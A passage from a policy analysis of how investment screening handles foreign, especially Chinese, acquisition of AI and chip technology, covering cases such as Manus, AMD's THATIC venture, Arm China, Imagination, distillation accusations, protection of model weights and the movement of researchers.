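Regaining the company may matter more to China than anything Meta had to hand over. Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff abroad, but new engineers will now work on its products in Beijing.

### What Meta may have kept

Meta's engineers had about five months with Manus before the companies separated their systems. In an internal memo seen by Bloomberg, Meta told staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems. The memo is the clearest evidence of what Meta kept, but it does not show that Meta copied the agent's own code, because the projects may have been reports or programs that employees had made with Manus.

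The valuable know-how was in the agent's harness, the software that decides what the agent remembers, which model or tool it uses next and how it divides up a task. An experienced engineer with access to the code and the people who wrote it could probably learn how most of it worked within weeks. Nobody has measured the true learning rate, but at the invented rate of 5% a month used earlier for the Newport chip factory, Meta would have learned 23% of what it lacked in five months. At 20% a month, which seems more realistic for software, it would have learned 67%.

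Manus had also published some of its know-how before Meta bought the company, and anyone at Meta could have read it. In July 2025 its co-founder Ji Yichao published an essay on what the team had learned about managing an agent's context, the information the model receives at each step.

Deutscher reports that Meta stepped up its own work on agents after the deal failed. The resulting app, Muse, passed five million downloads in 22 days, according to 虎嗅网. Meta may have used lessons from Manus in Muse, or it may have been able to build the app without them.

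Whatever Meta learned, the order could hardly have held back American AI agents in general, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had competing products, Codex and Claude Cowork. Xiao has pointed out that neither existed when his team built Manus, so by 2026 American developers had caught up with much of what made Manus unusual.

Some knowledge may even have moved towards China. Manus's staff worked in Meta's office and could use its internal data systems until June. While Meta owned Manus, its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million in December 2025 to $400–500 million by the end of June. If the staff learned from Meta how to run a much larger service, they took that experience with them. There is no direct evidence of this either, and Manus was growing fast before the purchase.

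The case provides little evidence about frontier models, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models. Meta did not gain frontier model weights or a team experienced in training the largest models. If Meta had bought a developer such as DeepSeek, separating the companies' systems in June would not have removed any weights Meta had already copied.

Returning to Chinese ownership could also weaken Manus's product. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. Manus has not published enough about its shareholders to show whether this rule covers it, but it is now working with Chinese model makers on its domestic product.

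### Founders, foreign investors and later deals

Chinese founders can no longer count on selling to an American technology company after moving abroad. Zhou advises them to consider this from the start, including when they decide where to do their research and who owns the patents. O'Melveny expects the order to discourage foreign purchases of AI companies that began in China, and suggests that some buyers approach the NDRC before closing a deal.

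Some founders will probably stay in China and plan to list in Hong Kong, as Zhipu and MiniMax did. Others may leave earlier, before they have built anything that Beijing could call Chinese technology. In that case, the order would deprive China of people who might otherwise have worked there for several years. China's travel limits on AI staff make it harder for some of them to leave.

Benchmark seems to have profited from its investment in Manus. If it paid $75 million for about 15% of the company, that stake would have been worth roughly $300 million at Meta's price eight months later, ignoring any dilution. Reports that Meta had paid the earlier investors suggest that Benchmark kept the profit, though the terms are unpublished. An American fund considering a similar investment would now have to allow for the risk that China blocks a sale. It might not be able to invest at all, because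 a proposed American rule would cover AI companies directed from China even if they had moved to Singapore.

In the same month as the Manus order, Beijing also demanded that Moonshot and other developers get approval before taking American money. This demand covers minority stakes that would not give an investor control under the Measures. It also lets officials act before an investor has learned anything, which they failed to do with Manus.

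Manus had little trouble replacing foreign money, since it raised its $500 million within about five weeks of becoming independent. Younger start-ups may find it harder, especially if Chinese funds offer them less now that a sale abroad is unlikely.

There is little evidence yet of how the order has affected later deals. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by the Associated Press, thought it could deter American technology companies from similar purchases. But such purchases were already rare, so a few months without one would not show that the order had deterred buyers.

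## How do deals escape review?

Investors sometimes break the rules by hiding who they are or skipping a required filing. In the best-known cases, though, they structured the deal so that the rules didn't apply, or found a target in a country with weaker rules. Better detection helps only against hidden and unfiled deals, so stopping the others requires different laws.

### Deals that nobody filed

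A non-notified transaction is one that the parties did not submit to CFIUS. This is legal unless the deal is of a kind that requires a filing.

The 2018 reform, FIRRMA, required CFIUS to set up a process for finding these deals. Its staff search commercial databases, news reports and classified intelligence. They also get tips from the public, referrals from other agencies and admissions from companies. CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases in 2025 but pursued few of them. The 2024 figures come from two law firms' summaries, Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* and Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

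| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated the deal | 98 | 90 |
| Treasury opened an official inquiry | 76 | 62 |
| CFIUS requested a filing | 12 | 9 |
| Parties filed, with or without a request | 17 | 11 |

Fewer than one in five inquiries in 2025 led to a filing. Most of the deals may have been harmless, or the committee may have had too few people to pursue them in a year of government shutdowns. An inquiry can bring a serious case to the committee, as it did with HieFo's purchase of Emcore's chip business.

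CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing in 2025 and was still investigating others that companies had admitted. The maximum fine is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Some filings are fraudulent, and a $1.25 million fine announced in 2024 was for one that contained forged documents and signatures. The only penalty announced under the outbound investment rules is the one against Amidi for an unreported investment.

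Under Britain's harsher 2021 Act, a purchase that needed approval and didn't get it has no legal effect, and the buyer can face up to five years in prison. Paine and colleagues note that ministers have up to five years to intervene in other deals.

These laws have made it riskier for investors not to report a deal, but some still don't. If an American developer's models aren't on an export control list, a foreign investor can often take a large stake without reporting it and wait to see whether regulators ask.

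### Investors behind a fund

A venture fund's general partner chooses the investments, while its limited partners supply most of the money. Suppose a Chinese state company puts $30 million into a fund in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman fund invests in a Californian fund, which buys 8% of an American AI start-up. The start-up knows the Californian fund owns the shares, and the Californian fund knows its money came from the Caymans, but either may be unaware of the state company.

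Deals can escape review legally. FDD (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes stakes that Chinese investors, including the country's largest sovereign wealth fund, have taken in American private equity and venture funds. It argues that these stakes give the investors access to technology as well as influence, and that CFIUS cannot review them. The claim about CFIUS is true only while the investor remains a passive limited partner.

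One example is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In March 2025, ProPublica reported on Delaware court records in which a SpaceX investor testified that the company accepted Chinese money if it came through the Cayman Islands or similar places. The records show how Chinese money could reach the company, but not that any Chinese investor learned anything about its technology.

Hidden limited partners also make it hard to measure Chinese investment. *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a Pentagon study (Brown and Singh, 2018), found that Chinese investors took part in 10–16% of American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. Deal databases usually name the fund that invested but not its limited partners, so such a count can miss Chinese money in an American fund.

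Congress deliberately exempted passive limited partners from review under FIRRMA because American funds raise a lot of money from foreign pension funds and similar investors. The outbound rules don't help, since they concern money leaving the United States. In March 2025 the Treasury also stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners, which removed one way of tracing investors.

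A concealed investor who receives only a yearly statement learns almost nothing about how a developer trains its models. The danger is that a general partner who sits on the developer's board, and wants the same investor's money for the next fund, could share that information in private conversation. Nobody monitoring the developer would know to look for a connection between the two.

### AMD's joint venture with THATIC

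In 2016 the American processor maker AMD gave Chinese partners the designs for a modern server chip without selling them any part of an American business. Its partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC. AMD set out the arrangement in its annual report for 2019:

- The partners created two companies in China. AMD received a majority of one and a minority of the other in exchange for patents.
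- THATIC paid for the companies' operations.
- AMD licensed technology to the venture for $293 million, payable as the work reached agreed milestones, plus a royalty on sales.
- In 2017 AMD signed a second agreement to help with development.

The deal probably used two companies because AMD shares with Intel the rights to x86, the set of basic commands that most server software uses. Keeping the x86 designs in a company that AMD majority-owned made it easier to argue that AMD had not handed those rights to an outsider. The other company, Hygon, turned the designs into products and sold them.

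CFIUS can review a joint venture only if someone contributes an American business to it and a foreign partner could control that business. Patents and a licence are not a business by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Pentagon officials tried to get AMD to file with CFIUS, and that AMD refused on the grounds that the committee had no power over joint ventures.

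AMD disputed much of the Journal's story. It said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 and heard no objections, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. Fortune (2019) noted that the Journal stood by its reporting. On either account, the government knew about the deal before the technology was transferred, so a better search for unfiled deals would not have changed the outcome.

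AMD may also have designed the chips to avoid export controls. TechNode (2019) relayed the Journal's claim that AMD removed features, such as encryption, that would clearly have brought the chips under those controls.

By 2018 Hygon was producing the Dhyana, a server processor closely based on AMD's first Zen design. Sugon, a supercomputer maker that owned most of THATIC, used the chip in its machines. The Commerce Department said that the Chinese military used some of these machines, and in June 2019 it added Sugon, THATIC and the two joint companies to the Entity List, which barred them from receiving further American technology without a licence.

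The listing came late, the year after AMD completed all the technical milestones of the 2017 agreement. AMD's chief executive had already said that the company would not license newer designs to the venture. Hygon kept the designs it had and went on developing them. It went public in Shanghai in 2022 and had revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2024.

How much time the venture saved China is disputed. A commentary in TechNode (2019) called the venture mostly hype. China already had access to x86 through Zhaoxin, a venture with the Taiwanese company VIA. According to the commentary, the real purpose was to let Sugon sell AMD's technology to the Chinese government as a domestic product. Hygon's later growth counts against this view, although Chinese state buyers' preference for domestic chips explains part of that growth. Zhaoxin's processors were also much slower than AMD's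 at the time, so the AMD licence probably saved Chinese server makers several years.

The benefit to AI is less clear. Processors like the Dhyana manage servers, but training large models depends mainly on accelerators. Hygon now sells accelerators too, but AMD's accounts do not show whether the licence helped to create them.

Congress considered closing this route in 2018. An early version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some transfers of technology to foreign joint ventures, but technology companies objected and Congress left the matter to export controls. The outbound rules now cover part of this route. They have included joint ventures since January 2025, and according to Steptoe, the COINS Act largely kept the existing types of covered deal. An American company that set up a similar chip design venture today would at least have to report it, and could not go ahead if the Chinese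 partner were on the Entity List.

A licensing deal that involves no shares may escape review. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that the rule proposed in October 2026 spares drug companies' licensing deals with China. If the final rule treats chip designs the same way, AMD could license the same designs for the same $293 million without a joint venture, and only export controls could stop it.

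### Arm China and the company seal

AMD had a majority of one of its ventures, but the British chip designer Arm gave up its majority in China. In 2018 Arm, which belonged to Japan's SoftBank, sold 51% of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of mostly Chinese investors for $775 million. The new joint venture, Arm China, received the exclusive right to license Arm's processor designs to Chinese customers.

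In June 2020, Arm China's board voted to remove the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which a Chinese company needs to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. The board's decision had little practical effect until local officials registered a new representative in April 2022.

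Arm told investors in the prospectus for its 2023 stock market listing that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China, although the venture provided about 24% of Arm's revenue. By then Arm China was also developing its own processor designs, including some for AI.

A government that approved a joint venture because the Western partner kept a large stake would therefore be relying on weak protection. Arm's control over which designs to send was a more useful safeguard, because Wu could not use the seal to get Arm China a design that had never left Britain. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell some of its most powerful designs to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

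The British government had no power under investment law to review the 2018 sale. The 2021 Act might apply to a similar deal now, since it also covers licences. The American outbound rules ordinarily wouldn't apply, because neither Arm nor SoftBank is American.

### Canyon Bridge goes to Britain

In September 2017, President Trump blocked Canyon Bridge's purchase of Lattice. Nine days later, Canyon Bridge agreed to pay £550 million for Imagination Technologies, a British company that designs graphics processors and licenses them to chipmakers. Imagination was in trouble because Apple, which provided about half its revenue, had announced that it would stop using Imagination's designs.

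Imagination also owned MIPS, a Californian processor business, which would have given CFIUS grounds to review the deal. It sold MIPS separately to an American investor. Canyon Bridge then bought a company with little left in the United States.

Britain's rules were weaker than America's, but ministers could still have intervened on security grounds when Canyon Bridge bought Imagination Technologies, because the company was large enough to qualify under ordinary merger law. They did not intervene. Almost all of Canyon Bridge's money came from China Reform, an investment company owned by the Chinese state.

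In April 2020, China Reform tried to put four of its representatives on Imagination's board. British ministers raised concerns, and Imagination called off the board meeting. Imagination's chief executive, Ron Black, left that month and later brought an employment claim, alleging that he had lost his job for opposing the transfer of technology to China.

Imagination continued to license graphics designs to Chinese companies, including Innosilicon, which announced a graphics chip based on them in 2020. UK-China Transparency, a British research group, has alleged that Imagination also trained engineers at Chinese chip companies in how the designs worked, which would be a more valuable transfer than the licence alone. Imagination has said it complied with export and trade laws.

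Imagination could have sold the licences without a Chinese owner, because selling designs was its business and it needed to replace Apple as a customer. Ownership would have mattered more for training, or for a plan to move engineers and development to China, which an independent company would have had less reason to accept. The public evidence doesn't settle how much of either took place.

The American decision still kept Lattice's programmable chip technology from Canyon Bridge, because the Imagination designs it bought in Britain were no substitute. But the decision also left the fund with money to spend elsewhere. Imagination may have been the better purchase for training AI models, since its graphics processors are closer than Lattice's chips to the ones used for that work.

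The 2021 Act has largely closed this route in Britain. A buyer of Imagination would now need approval first. The 2017 purchase is too old for ministers to undo under the Act, but they could examine a new licence from Imagination.

Other countries' rules still differ. Paine and colleagues note that Germany lowered its threshold for high-tech industries to 20% in 2021, while Britain requires notification only above 25%. A buyer acquiring a 22% stake might therefore have to notify Germany but not Britain. The revised EU regulation will narrow such gaps, but national governments will still make the decisions, so a buyer could look for the most lenient one.

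The company being bought, rather than its buyer, can also relocate, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. The proposed American outbound rule would cover companies that relocate but remain under Chinese direction. It would not apply to past deals, as Wiley points out in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### How much gets through?

AMD, Arm and Imagination are familiar examples because they were large companies that left public accounts, court claims and angry former executives. A $5 million investment in a private start-up through two offshore funds leaves very little for a journalist to find. The known cases prove that these routes exist, but they are not a representative sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how much technology or money escapes review.

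The thousands of unfiled deals that CFIUS identified don't answer the question either, since most may be harmless. One way to estimate the number of harmful deals it misses would be to compare its sources. In an invented example, database searches turn up 40 harmful deals and public tips turn up 20, of which 10 are in both groups. The databases caught half of the deals known from tips. If they also caught half of all harmful deals, the total is 80:

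Total ≈ (found in databases × found through tips) ÷ found in both = (40 × 20) ÷ 10 = 80

Staff would have found 50 of these and missed 30. But the method assumes that a deal missing from the databases is just as likely as any other to prompt a tip. An investor who hides behind an offshore fund probably avoids both the databases and tips, so the true number of missed deals would be higher. CFIUS doesn't publish how much its sources overlap.

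Random checks would be more reliable. Officials could pick 200 unfiled AI funding rounds at random and trace every investor. If six had a concealed Chinese investor with access to technical information, the estimated rate would be about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. No government appears to have published such a check.

The number of deals that escape review is a poor guide to how much technology they transfer. AMD's single licence probably gave China more usable know-how than hundreds of passive fund stakes could have, and AMD told the government about it in advance. Gaps in the law may therefore matter more than secrecy, though deals that stayed secret can't be included in the comparison. For a frontier AI developer, the nearest equivalents to AMD's deal would be a licence to run its models abroad, a joint research project, or a rival hiring its team without buying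 the company.

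## Can screening keep model weights and their capabilities from spreading?

Screening can stop a foreign buyer from taking over the company that trained a model and getting its weights. Most of the other ways a model's abilities spread involve no investment.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Is there an investment to review? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the developer | Weights, training code, data and unreleased models | Yes |
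| Sharing with a partner | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes the weights | Only if the partner also takes a stake |
| Theft | Weights, or secrets about how to train them | No |
| Open release | The weights | No |
| Distillation through paid access | Answers to use in training another model | No |

### A file that anyone can copy

Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, and a data centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in about 37 minutes.

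Nexperia lost the Newport chip factory when Britain forced it to sell, but a company forced to sell an AI developer could secretly keep a copy of the model weights. Conditions on a deal therefore have to take effect before the investor can access the weights.

While the parties negotiate, the developer can let the buyer test the model through its ordinary interface and keep the weights out of the documents it shares. CFIUS can impose temporary conditions during a review. If it then approves a minority stake, a mitigation agreement could require the developer to:

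- keep every copy of the weights on listed machines that the investor can't reach
- give access only to named employees, and require two of them to approve any transfer
- limit how much data can leave those machines
- send the access logs to an outside auditor

The limit on outgoing data works because text is tiny compared with weights. A group of machines limited to one megabyte per second could still send out more than 100,000 words of answers a second, but copying K3 would take a month, which gives an auditor time to notice. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had adopted such a limit.

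None of this works well for a full takeover, because the new owner can replace the people who guard the weights. CFIUS would have to block the purchase, exclude the models from it, or put government-approved Americans in charge.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to imitate the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

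In the original version of distillation, published by Google researchers in 2015, the student learned from the probability the teacher gave every possible answer. If the teacher rates a photo 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% cat, the student also learns that this dog looks somewhat like a wolf. Paying users of a language model usually see only the words it outputs, so the student learns less from each answer and the developer needs more answers.

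Distillation works best for skills that are fully visible in the teacher's answers, such as solving a maths problem step by step. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by training an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger model, R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American maths competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%.

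Student models learn much less about anything the prompts leave out. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often rated the small models' answers as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly picked up its style and hardly improved on tasks that were rare in the training examples. The answers also don't reveal the teacher model's design or how its developer trained it. Toner points out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

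### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, which focused on coding, tool use and computer vision. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company.

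OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar attempts in a letter to the House that month. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Google had also reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini but did not name the company responsible, according to Lawfare.

If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled roughly 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, too little to replace the first and longest stage of training. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment, enough to help in the later stages, when developers teach a model particular skills. At $15 per million tokens, the exchanges would have cost about $480,000, less than the price of a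 useful stake in Anthropic.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the companies allegedly hid by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When an American developer blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another.

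Like investment screening, Anthropic's ban on customers with majority Chinese ownership depends on knowing who is behind a customer, which the resellers concealed.

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. They wrote more cautiously that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

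### How much of China's progress does it explain?

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. In July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and credited its gains to a new design, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026). Moonshot says the design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model, K2.

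China's Ministry of Commerce went further in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dismissing the accusations as lacking any evidence and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is not a strong argument, because a developer can prepare most of a model independently and add distilled examples in the last few weeks.

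Some doubts about the distillation claims came from the American side. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked K3 for other reasons but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, Li reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence in K3's case, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. These comments all came before the September advisory, in which the agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable 5.

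Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Account records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers, and only the accused companies could do this with their own models and data.

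Even a modest benefit can spread. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. If that developer releases its weights, others can do this without an account.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the inquiry covered where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies obtain them. Over seven months, investigators collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

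The company documents are good evidence that American businesses choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as the best. The committees also claim that much of China's progress comes from copying American models, but they cite federal investigations for this, so their report should not count as independent confirmation of the September advisory.

People can use open-weight models without owning any part of the companies that developed them, which limits what investment screening can do. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. Someone can also remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September and October, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and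 other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

### How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

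The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI measures the general gap with an index that combines many benchmarks, and estimates that it has recently been about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It tracks cyber capabilities separately in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

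| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide to new tasks, because developers can practise for a public test, sometimes by accident when its questions turn up in their training data. The same caution applies to K3's results on Moonshot's own benchmarks, where it generally beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

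A model several months behind the frontier can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

### What open release does to a policy based on ownership

Once a company publishes a model's weights, blocking a purchase of the company no longer protects that model. It can still protect what the company hasn't released, such as its next model, its training data and its code.

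For closed models, the lags in the table limit how long blocking a purchase can delay a country with no strong developers of its own. The delay might be longer for a specialised model, such as one for biology, if nobody releases an open equivalent.

China is in a different position because its own developers make most of the best open-weight models. It doesn't have to wait for a foreign company to release anything, so the lag mostly measures its own progress. If distillation has shortened that lag, better defences against distillation would lengthen it again, and blocking a Chinese takeover of an American developer would then delay China for longer.

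Ownership does affect future releases. A new owner can publish a closed developer's weights or stop an open developer from publishing more. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government that relies on an open-weight developer might therefore want to screen the developer's sale to keep new models coming, even though it could not take back models already released.

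### How well do developers protect their weights?

Known breaches give little reason for confidence in AI companies' security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. As far as is known, neither theft involved weights, but Toner points out that an important training secret may fit in a single sentence, too short for any limit on outgoing data to catch.

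*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, described five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most attacks by the most capable states. It identified many improvements that developers could make immediately, such as keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to them and hiring outsiders to try to break in. Protection against the strongest states would take years of investment. When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it said that the new standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

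Developers still decide most of their own security measures. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should take responsibility for security at frontier developers. A mitigation agreement could help a little, since CFIUS can make better security a condition of a foreign investment, and the new protections would help prevent theft by anyone. But a developer with no foreign investors would not have to accept such a condition.

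Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Toner recommends that companies share information about attacks and get help with monitoring misuse, because these measures also work against other threats. A White House memo in April promised more information sharing, although Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the specific commitments. In September the three security agencies also suggested that developers secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. This could spoil a rival's training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why.

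### Takeovers, insolvency sales and close partnerships

Screening can make a real difference when a foreign buyer wants to take over a developer with recent, closed models. The buyer would get things that distillation can't provide, including unreleased models and the ability to keep training from the weights. CFIUS can review any such takeover, but it must act before the deal closes, because the buyer could copy the weights within a day.

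An insolvent developer is a more tempting target, because its creditors want the highest price quickly and may not care much who pays. When the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it for $257 million. An American buyer took A123's military business for about $2 million, and CFIUS approved the Chinese purchase. A court could similarly split up an AI developer and sell the weights to a domestic buyer or have them deleted. But the weights may not be worth much by then. If the company ran out of money for training eight months before the auction, free models can probably do most of what its own can.

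Partnerships are harder to screen, because a foreign company that hosts a developer's models or adapts them for its own market may need the weights without buying any shares. If the partner does invest, officials can require that the developer's staff run the machines and that the partner receive only the model's outputs. The partner could still distil the model by training another one on those outputs, but it would have to collect them one at a time, and the developer could watch for this.

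## Can screening keep researchers and know-how from moving?

Investment screening rarely applies when researchers change employers, even if they know how to train a frontier model. CFIUS can review a foreign takeover of the company they work for, but a foreign rival can usually hire them without buying anything. Trade secret law, export rules and visa policy cover some of these cases.

### What researchers know

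A training recipe is the set of choices behind a training run, such as how to mix the data, how quickly to adjust the model's parameters and when to move from general text to worked problems. Developers test most of these choices on small models, because a mistake in a large run can waste millions of dollars of computing.

Many of the trials fail, and knowing which ones failed can save other developers from repeating them. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described two methods that had not worked well: grading each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through possible answers much as a chess program searches through moves. But developers keep most of their failures private, so an outsider who wants to learn about them usually has to hire someone who was there.

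Preparing data takes similar judgement. Staff have to remove duplicates and low-quality text from billions of web pages, then decide how much computer code or mathematics to add.

Running a large cluster of chips is a separate skill. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers who have dealt with such failures know how often to save the model's progress and how to find a faulty chip among thousands.

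Recipes go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year-old recipe needs about 2.8 times as much computing as a current one. Skill at diagnosing a failing training run probably stays useful much longer, so a rival might still want an engineer whose recipes are old.

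### Hiring without investing

In 2025 Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, left for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Hiring a researcher gives a company no shares in the previous employer and no power over it, so CFIUS had no transaction to review.

Hiring then spreads know-how within China. Nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If a Chinese developer learned something valuable from an American investment, competitors could soon learn it by hiring the developer's staff.

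### Could a foreign company copy Microsoft's deal with Inflection?

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up that had trained its own large models. The hires included two of the three founders, and one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft already had a small stake in Inflection and did not buy the company, which continued under a new chief executive.

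Britain's competition authority considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team, its know-how and a licence to use what the team had built. It allowed the deal because it did not expect competition to suffer. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business there.

If a Chinese company had made Inflection the same offer, the deal would have fallen somewhere between two cases in the CFIUS regulations. A foreign company that only licenses technology is not subject to review, but one that takes over an entire operation, including its facilities, customer lists, technology and staff, is subject to review even if it buys no shares. The Chinese company would have had the models and most of the people, but Inflection would have kept its chatbot, its corporate existence and the right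 to license the same models to others.

CFIUS could argue that the team and the licence together amounted to the business, as the British authority did under a different law. It can also review an arrangement designed to evade review, but it would have to show that evasion was the purpose. As I read the rules, CFIUS would probably claim the power to review a copy of the Inflection deal, but no public decision settles whether it has that power.

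The parties would often have no duty to file with CFIUS. It would almost certainly notice seventy people changing jobs at once, but they could start work before it acted. An order to undo the deal could then cancel the licence and require the buyer to delete the models, but it couldn't make the staff return to Inflection.

A patient buyer could avoid the question by skipping the licence and hiring ten of the best engineers over a year. CFIUS would have little basis for treating that as a takeover. If the start-up were British, ministers could call in the licence under the National Security and Investment Act, but they too would have little basis for treating the hiring as a takeover.

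### Where leading researchers work

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study of authors at the AI conference NeurIPS. The study traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors in 2025, using histories the authors had entered themselves (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). The 2019 figures in the table are only roughly comparable with those for later years because they come from a sample of 675 authors (Sheehan and Zhuang, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, 2025).

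| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
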